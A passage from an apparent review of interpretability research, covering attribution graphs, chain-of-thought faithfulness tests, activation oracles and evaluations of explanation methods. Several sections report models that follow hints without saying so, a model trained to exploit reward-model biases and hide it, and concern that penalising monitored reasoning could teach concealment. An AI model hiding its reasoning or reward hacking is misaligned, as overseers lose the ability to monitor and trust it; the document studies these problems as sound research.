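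Running the model once per component is slow when the model is large. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a faster approximation that multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of m. This is close to gradient × input, with the corrupted activation as the baseline, and it can likewise fail when the gradient changes between the two activations.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of a component C that becomes active only if A and B are both active. Copying A's clean activation into the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but copying A's corrupted activation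 into the clean run breaks the answer. If C needs only one of the two, A's clean activation restores the answer and its corrupted activation does not break it. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When researchers disable a head that copies the right name, a backup head partly takes over, so the disabled head looks less important than it was.

Results can also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, re-examined an influential finding that language models recall facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, mainly in their early-middle MLP layers. The original study had corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the subject. When Zhang and Nanda did the same with GPT-2 XL, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they instead replaced the Eiffel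 Tower with the Colosseum, the peak almost disappeared. They suspect that noise puts the network into states it never reaches on real text, and recommend swapping in similar words.

### Circuits

A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that carry out a computation. The term was first defined in work on image classifiers, where the components are features, meaning directions in activation space, and the connections are the weights between them. Many researchers now use the word more loosely, for almost any part of the network that accounts for a behaviour. Two teams can therefore report different circuits for the same behaviour if one describes the circuit in terms of attention heads and the other in terms of features.

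In the best-known example from a language model, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small does the John and Mary task with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which the paper sorts into seven classes. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* condenses this account into three steps: identify the names, find the repeated one, and predict the other. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Others pass this information to the final token, where it steers "name mover" heads away from "John", so they copy "Mary" into the prediction.

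Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour, whether it omits anything important and whether it includes anything unnecessary. They call the first property faithfulness, but it is closer to fidelity because the test compares outputs. The tests supported their account but exposed gaps in it. Finding the circuit took a lot of manual work. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time, they never detected more than one of the three name mover heads.

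### Replacing layers with readable parts

Heads and neurons are awkward units for a circuit because many are polysemantic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, instead built circuits from the features of a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces the activations it receives, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer.

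In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the MLP layer's true output y_ℓ. E and D are the encoder and decoder weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the sum of ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

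Training a transcoder is distillation carried out component by component. The teachers are the MLP layers, the student is the transcoder, and the targets are the layers' outputs instead of the network's final probabilities. Because a transcoder has to reproduce these intermediate results, it has less room than an ordinary student to reach the answer by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues hope this helps but say it is no guarantee, since a transcoder could match every output in its training data and still have learned a different function.

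A replacement model uses the features in place of the MLP layers and keeps the original attention layers. For an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to it. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow.

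The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the original attention patterns, which determine how much each head copies from each token. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original network on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the corrections guarantee it. Like LIME's linear model, the local replacement model may behave differently from the network when the input or an activation changes.

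### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the error terms, which are the corrections that the researchers added. The connection from a source node s to a target node t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is how much the input to t changes per unit of a_s. This is gradient × input, applied to one step inside the network at a time. It has none of its usual trouble with changing slopes, because fixing the attention patterns and replacing the MLP layers makes each feature's input a plain sum of contributions. If one source has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.25, they contribute 1.5 and −0.5, and the target's total input is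 1.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Software removes those with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a graph that explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes" and draw a simpler diagram by hand.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

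Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=". Addition suits this kind of work because researchers can record a feature's strength on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly which sums activate it.

The graph has parallel paths. On one, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination ("_6 + _9"), which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer and lead to a feature for sums near 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

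Combination features such as "_6 + _9" are necessary because of how features work. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, so its total input for x + y has the form u(x) + v(y). It follows that

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both terms on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must too. A feature that responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 will therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the network needs an intermediate step.

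To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model answered 98, which matches keeping the tens digit and taking the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the size path but didn't change the last digit. The tests support the claim that the paths are separate, but the graph wasn't precise enough to predict every digit.

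A second study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), found the same mechanism in text that contains no explicit sum. The model had to predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995, and the "_6 + _9" feature was active. When the researchers replaced it with "_9 + _9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence than the original tests because the feature had the expected effect in a quite different setting.

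The addition case also shows how easily people mislabel features. Looking only at examples of text, the researchers had thought a "_6 + _9" feature represented sums ending in 5. They could correct the label because they could check it against a complete table of sums, but nobody has a comparable table for a feature that seems to represent harmful requests.

### How much the graphs explain

Another of Anthropic's case studies uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model uses an intermediate step, although the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

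The researchers selected these successful examples. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt and the other 39% to error terms, which nobody can interpret.

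Broader tests on the original network gave mixed results. The graphs ranked the effects of one feature on another reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.72 between the predicted influence and the effect of removing the earlier feature. When the researchers changed an activation in both the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the two models diverged considerably over further layers. The case studies were also weaker tests than they might appear, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and reported results for the layer where the change had the most effect.

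The graphs omit some kinds of computation. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it can't explain why a head copied from one token instead of another. In a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, in which a head picked out that word because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside the right option, but not to whatever identified 1945 as correct. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a model may answer a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

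Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person reading a graph can sometimes spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture after one or two hours. Intervention tests take additional time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. At that rate, it would be impractical to read graphs for the thousands of words a model may write while solving a hard problem.

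### Later work and automation

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for models with public weights, and a website for exploring the graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies the method to a model's written reasoning. It traces selected tokens to build a compact graph for each sentence, with the aim of detecting reasoning that doesn't match the model's internal computation.

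It is unclear whether circuit tracing needs transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on a single high-end chip. They judged this worthwhile because transcoder features scored much better than neurons on their measures of interpretability and accuracy. But *ADAG* (2026), which describes attribution graphs automatically, cites Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse. Both results could hold, because a small circuit can still consist of neurons that are hard to label. If neurons are good enough, researchers could avoid the replacement model and its errors.

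Automation has advanced most in grouping features. Ameisen and colleagues had tried clustering algorithms, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. Later that year, Birardi and Paulo (2025) took up the problem in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (August 2026) reported success with a simple approach, in which a language model groups features using their descriptions. On automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. The researchers then annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and used a language model to select those that deserved human attention.

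This removes much of the labour, but mostly from producing hypotheses. A group labelled "Texas" may be easy to understand without determining the answer, so someone still has to run the intervention to check. The capitals task is also a famous example with a known solution, and an AI system that has read about a circuit can appear to have discovered it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 describes the John and Mary circuit, lists specific heads and refers to published work on it, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic. Automated methods therefore need testing on circuits that nobody has yet described.

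## Can a network's workings be put into words?

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the 1, but its attribution graph showed parallel paths instead. Its reply is a self-explanation, a reason a model gives for its answer when asked. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer can depend on this text because the model uses it as input for every new token. Researchers have also begun to train models to describe a network's activations in words. These three kinds of text relate to the network's computation in different ways, so each needs its own tests.

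### Hints that change the answer

The usual test of reasoning text adds a hint to a question and checks whether the text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
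4. Count how often the reasoning text in these cases acknowledges the hint.

If a hint in the prompt causes a model to switch its answer, reasoning text that omits the hint is not faithful. In 2025, Chen and others found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights and got much higher rates. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 switches, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged it least often (35.5%) when told that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, and most often (79.4%) when told that the hint came from a stolen answer key.

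This doesn't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in the new test, nearly twice its earlier figure, and Young suspects that the hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledgement was looser. The results also depend on which classifier judges the responses. A second classifier put the overall rate at 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first.

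A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt only told the models to select an option, so they may have had no reason to mention the hint in their answers. Either way, users who see only the final answer miss most of the acknowledgements. Some developers withhold the reasoning text to make their models harder to copy.

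### When the model needs the reasoning text

Emmons and others argued in 2025 that these results understate the value of reasoning text. A model can follow a simple hint in a single pass through the network, and the text it then writes may only rationalise the choice. But if following the hint requires a calculation it can't do in one pass, the model has to write out the steps, where a reader can see them.

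Emmons and others tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, extended the test to eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The simple hint stated an option outright, while the complex ones gave a rule for working it out, such as a piece of modular arithmetic. Their measure of unfaithfulness was

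Δ = (rate of following the hint without mentioning it) − (rate of choosing that option with no hint)

If a model follows the hint without mentioning it on 30% of questions and would have chosen that option on 5% anyway, Δ is 0.25. With simple hints, Δ ranged from 0.03 to 0.38 (GPT-5.5). With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models, including GPT-5.5 at 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints, but almost always wrote that it was doing so.

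This supports the argument well for current models. However, the experiment doesn't show whether a model failed to work out the hint or was less willing to use it once it had to reason openly. The tasks that require written steps also differ between models. In multiplication of large numbers, reasoning text raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. As models become able to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning.

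The models also tended to write out their use of a hint even when they could have worked it out silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit, and warn that the habit could disappear if developers penalised models for reasoning that a monitor flags.

### Do self-explanations predict what a model will do?

Hint tests look for one omission at a time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether a self-explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the case and the decision, and has to predict the first model's decision about a similar patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If its accuracy in the two conditions is A₀ and A₁, the score is

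gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy improves from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because the explanation removed 30% of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It averaged 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

In roughly 5–15% of cases, the explanation left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle is a respectable reason, and a reader who saw only the first case would probably accept it. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of respectable reasons. Ordinary training doesn't compare a model's explanation with the computation behind its answer, so the fluency of an explanation doesn't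 indicate whether it is faithful to that computation.

A high gain doesn't prove faithfulness either. The test scores correct predictions, as a fidelity score does, so the bank's unfaithful decision tree would have scored well on it.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A model's own account may omit information that its activations contain. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations directly. The researchers run the target model on a text and save some of its activations. They then give the oracle, a further-trained copy of the target, a prompt with a placeholder for each saved activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add the saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h in an early layer:

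h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so that it neither swamps the oracle's own activation nor disappears into it.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about instructions that the target had received, such as what tone to adopt
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved activations

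The prediction examples need no labels, so researchers can make them from any text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer recipe that feeds activations from every layer to the oracle and devotes 37.5% of the data to modelling the user.

To check the answers, researchers plant a fact in the target. One test used models trained to give clues to a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It also did better than such methods on two other kinds of secret, but a method that used only the target's outputs beat it on one of the three. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on invented biographies and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. The oracle got about 14% of the details right for models with public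 weights and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

These scores are impressive given that the oracle never saw activations from a model with a planted fact during training, but a user would still get many wrong answers. The oracle usually answers even when its confidence is low, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty. Extra training on the relevant activations can make the oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from secret-word models can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

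### Checking a description by reconstructing the activation

Planted facts test only the questions that researchers think to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder with a passage of text in place of the list of features. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

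FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many activations. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing h̄ scores 0.

Without preparation, the verbaliser produces nonsense, so both models first train on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and guesses what a model would be processing at the end of each one. This brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can use, and raises the FVE to 0.6–0.8.

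The method can reveal influences that a model's output leaves out. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence of the reward's influence than the descriptions alone, though the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear on the public version of the model.

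They also tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its responses, and to hide that it did so. AI agents with access to the descriptions could identify the cause without searching the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

But many of the descriptions are wrong about the text the model is reading. According to a critique, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's claims about themes were right, but only 24% of its claims about details were. The critique's main experiment used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and started training with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of one that started normally, even though 99.3% of its claims were false. Even with the normal start, the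 share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

So the reconstructor can recover an activation from a description that would mislead a person. One possible reason is that the false descriptions usually still quoted the last token correctly, and that token may carry most of the useful information. Another is that the errors are consistent. If the verbaliser reliably writes "pottery" for texts about textiles, the reconstructor can learn to map "pottery" to textiles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, or translating them into French, barely affected reconstruction. This is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but it doesn't rule out consistent errors, which would survive translation.

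Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming those claims by other methods. This seems right, and it treats the descriptions as a source of hypotheses. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions suggested that this was because it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies.

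### Does a network have privileged access to itself?

A model's explanations of itself would be especially valuable if it could report facts about its own computation that an outside observer could not work out from its behaviour. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the idea that models can do this the privileged access hypothesis.

The strongest evidence that a network's workings can be put into words comes from specially trained models. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained two models to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3-8B. One task was to predict its output after activation patching, and the other was to predict its answer after a hint was removed. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

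| Model making the predictions | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Qwen had a clear advantage in predicting itself, but only after training. The advantage may come from compatible activations rather than anything like introspection. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features about as well as the model itself did. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9 out of 100. After the researchers aligned its activations with those of Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 74.1, close to Llama-3.1-8B's own 76.2.

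Ordinary self-explanations have a small advantage over explanations from other models. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, the gain in prediction fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. The other models' explanations provided about 90% of the benefit, presumably because a sensible account of the case helps prediction regardless of which model writes it.

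Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that 12 models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user. Even when the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24 on average. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The most advanced models did no better. Asking models about themselves consistently made the predictions more flattering.

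These results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues asked models for their reasons for a particular decision, which a model may partly retain. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often models behave in certain ways across many situations, which no single run of the network computes. A model's account of a decision it has just made therefore deserves a little more trust than its description of its own character.

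In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that even real privileged access would not be introspection. Earlier work had found that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers added a concept vector to their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The four models they tested, all with public weights, often reported tampering in this condition too, so they may have been detecting something unusual without identifying its source. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could also pass a detection test. Researchers would have to examine the mechanism that produces the report to distinguish this kind of detection from self-monitoring.

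## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the network?

Heat maps, circuits and verbal descriptions can all be convincing and wrong, so researchers need tests that don't rely on how sensible an explanation looks. They can easily check a network's predictions against labelled photographs, but they have no such labels for the evidence the network used.

Some researchers check whether a heat map highlights the object, as a substitute for testing faithfulness directly. A heat map for "boat" scores well if it highlights the boat. But if the network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heat map will highlight the water and score badly. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which presents a new kind of heat map, reports location scores but treats them only as a proxy, because the evidence a model relies on may not be where a person would mark it.

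Other tests start from something that should happen if an explanation is faithful, and check whether it does.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses that knowledge. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the heat maps after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared the heat maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

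Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through the network, barely changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, barely changed either. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Such a map would not help an engineer find a fault in the network.

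With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, because these methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the background pixels are zero and therefore score zero whatever the weights are, so even an untrained network produces a map in the shape of the digit. The signs of the scores, however, no longer matched the original ones. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately with signs included, but stayed much higher with signs ignored.

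Whether a method passes the test can therefore depend on how the researcher measures similarity. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the researcher randomises the weights. The test can rule a method out, but passing it doesn't show that the method's maps are right, since a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass.

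### Deleting the top-ranked features

The deletion and insertion tests that Bhusal and colleagues ran on concepts also work on individual pixels. The researcher removes pixels from the image, or adds them to a blank or blurred one, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks the probability of the predicted class.

The altered images are unlike anything in the training data, which makes the results hard to interpret. If a photograph has grey holes in it, the probability may fall because the training images had no such holes, rather than because the missing pixels mattered. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared different ways of filling the holes and found that the fillings that removed information best also took the images furthest from the training data. Using a model to paint in plausible content did not solve the problem. Insertion is also biased, because the starting image is already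 unnatural and the test favours methods whose first few pixels make it look normal again.

A high probability can also mislead. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that researchers can make a network highly confident even on blank black images. A good insertion score therefore doesn't show that the network processes the remaining pixels as it processed the original picture. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, results also depend on the size of the removed patches and on whether the researcher tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

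Hooker and others proposed retraining as a remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their method, remove-and-retrain, deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on what is left. Because the new network is trained on images with deleted pixels, those pixels must have carried information if its accuracy falls. On artificial data with known informative features, accuracy held steady until the deletions reached those features, after 75% of all features had been removed. On real photographs, several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used the same test on a set of small photographs and found that when pixels were deleted according to Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not fall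 until 70% of them were gone.

However, retraining means that the test is run on a different network. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the accuracy of the retrained networks reflects which features matter in the dataset more than which features the original network used. For example, if an analyst deletes the postcodes from the data of the bank whose network decides loans by postcode, a retrained network can use income instead and make nearly the same decisions. Accuracy would hardly fall, so the test would wrongly reject the explanation that the original network relied on postcodes.

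The scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished heat maps without using the model or the data. This can't add information about the model, yet it often raised the score. They traced the effect to a bias towards blurry maps. A small difference between two methods on this test is therefore weak evidence that one is truer to the network, particularly if one produces smoother maps.

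### Planting a rule

Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer if they decide in advance what the network has to learn. Kim and colleagues did this with captions of varying reliability. *Zorro* (2021), a method for explaining networks that process graphs, uses artificial graphs with groups of five points attached in the shape of a house. The network needs to recognise the houses to predict the labels, so a good explanation should pick them out.

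The key is correct only if the network has learned the planted rule and not some other pattern that produces the same labels. To check this, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*) trained small transformers to copy a token from earlier in the prompt after one cue, and to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list after another. They disabled components directly and confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules. Their circuit-finding software then detected the difference in these models.

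Planted rules are much simpler than most of what a large network learns, so a method that finds them may still fail on a real task. But if a method can't find a simple rule that the network is known to use, there is little reason to trust it on anything harder.

### Explanation as teaching

An applicant who studies a university's past admissions can learn to predict its future ones. If the admissions committee's explanations of its past decisions improve those predictions, they have told the applicant something about how the committee decides. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turned this idea into a test. A student model S learns to imitate a teacher model T, with or without explanations of T's outputs, and its score is the simulation accuracy:

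A(S, T) = share of new inputs x for which S(x) = T(x)

This is the student's fidelity, and the value of the explanations is the amount by which they raise it.

The main teacher was a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5% accuracy. Each attribution method highlighted the 10% of words it scored highest. The students received highlights during training but not on the test reviews, where highlights could have revealed the answer. To check this safeguard, the researchers included a code that highlighted the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one. The table shows how often one student, which learned to direct its attention to the highlighted words, agreed with the teacher.

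| Source of the highlights | Trained on 1,000 reviews (%) | Trained on 2,000 reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| Code for the answer | 82.8 | 88.3 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| Attention weights | 93.9 | 95.2 |

LIME's highlights were no better than no highlights. Yet LIME came first when Pruthi and colleagues tested highlights by deleting the highlighted words or keeping only those words. They suggest LIME did well because it fits its linear model to sentences with missing words, which are much like the sentences in these tests. If so, its success there is weak evidence of how the teacher handles ordinary reviews.

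The teaching test needs controls too. One weaker student, trained on 4,000 reviews, agreed with the teacher 71.1% of the time without highlights and 78.8% when it was also trained to predict highlights from Integrated Gradients. But the score also rose to 75.8% with random highlights and 77.4% with the code for the answer. The result for random highlights suggests that more than half of the gain from Integrated Gradients may not have depended on which words the method chose.

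Pruthi and colleagues also tried the test on people. They divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups, which saw words highlighted by LIME, by attention weights or at random. Each worker saw 40 reviews with highlights and predicted the model's output on another 20 without them. The model had misjudged half of the reviews, so the workers could not do well by judging the reviews themselves. They were right 68% of the time with LIME, 69% with attention weights and 75% with random words. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that random highlights are better. It suggests that a method that helps a student model may not help a person, though 40 examples may be too few to learn from. Hase and Bansal had earlier given people 16 or 32 examples and also found no significant difference between many of the methods they tested.

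Using student models as a substitute for people is therefore risky. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that researchers must measure whether people can understand a model, using independent evaluators rather than experts who are confirming what they already expect.

Like Mayne and colleagues' test of self-explanations, the teaching test is designed to reward any explanation that improves prediction, whether or not it gives the real cause. A true explanation therefore scores nothing if it is too complicated for the student to use.

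### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even a perfectly computed explanation sometimes can't support the prediction a user wants to make. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for questions about how a model behaves near a given input, such as whether slightly raising a feature would raise the output.

Suppose two models predict a crop's yield from rainfall, with no rain as the baseline. In the first model, every centimetre of rain adds 1 tonne. In the second, each of the first 5 centimetres adds 3 tonnes, and each further centimetre takes 1 tonne away. At 10 centimetres, both models predict 10 tonnes. Because rainfall is the only feature, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give it a score of 10 in both models. A farmer can't tell from this score whether to water the field, because more water raises the predicted yield in the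 first model and lowers it in the second. A developer can exploit such gaps between a model's explanation and its behaviour to make the model look harmless under some explanation methods.

The main theorem has conditions on the method, the network and the baseline:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the change from the baseline output.
- The method is linear, which here means that if a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score that it would get alone.
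- The network comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off, as neural networks are.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Under these conditions, any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour satisfies

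specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it detects none when the behaviour is absent, each taken for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the attribution is no better than guessing. Han and colleagues had shown that every explanation of this type fails in some neighbourhood, but here the failure can occur in the one the user asked about.

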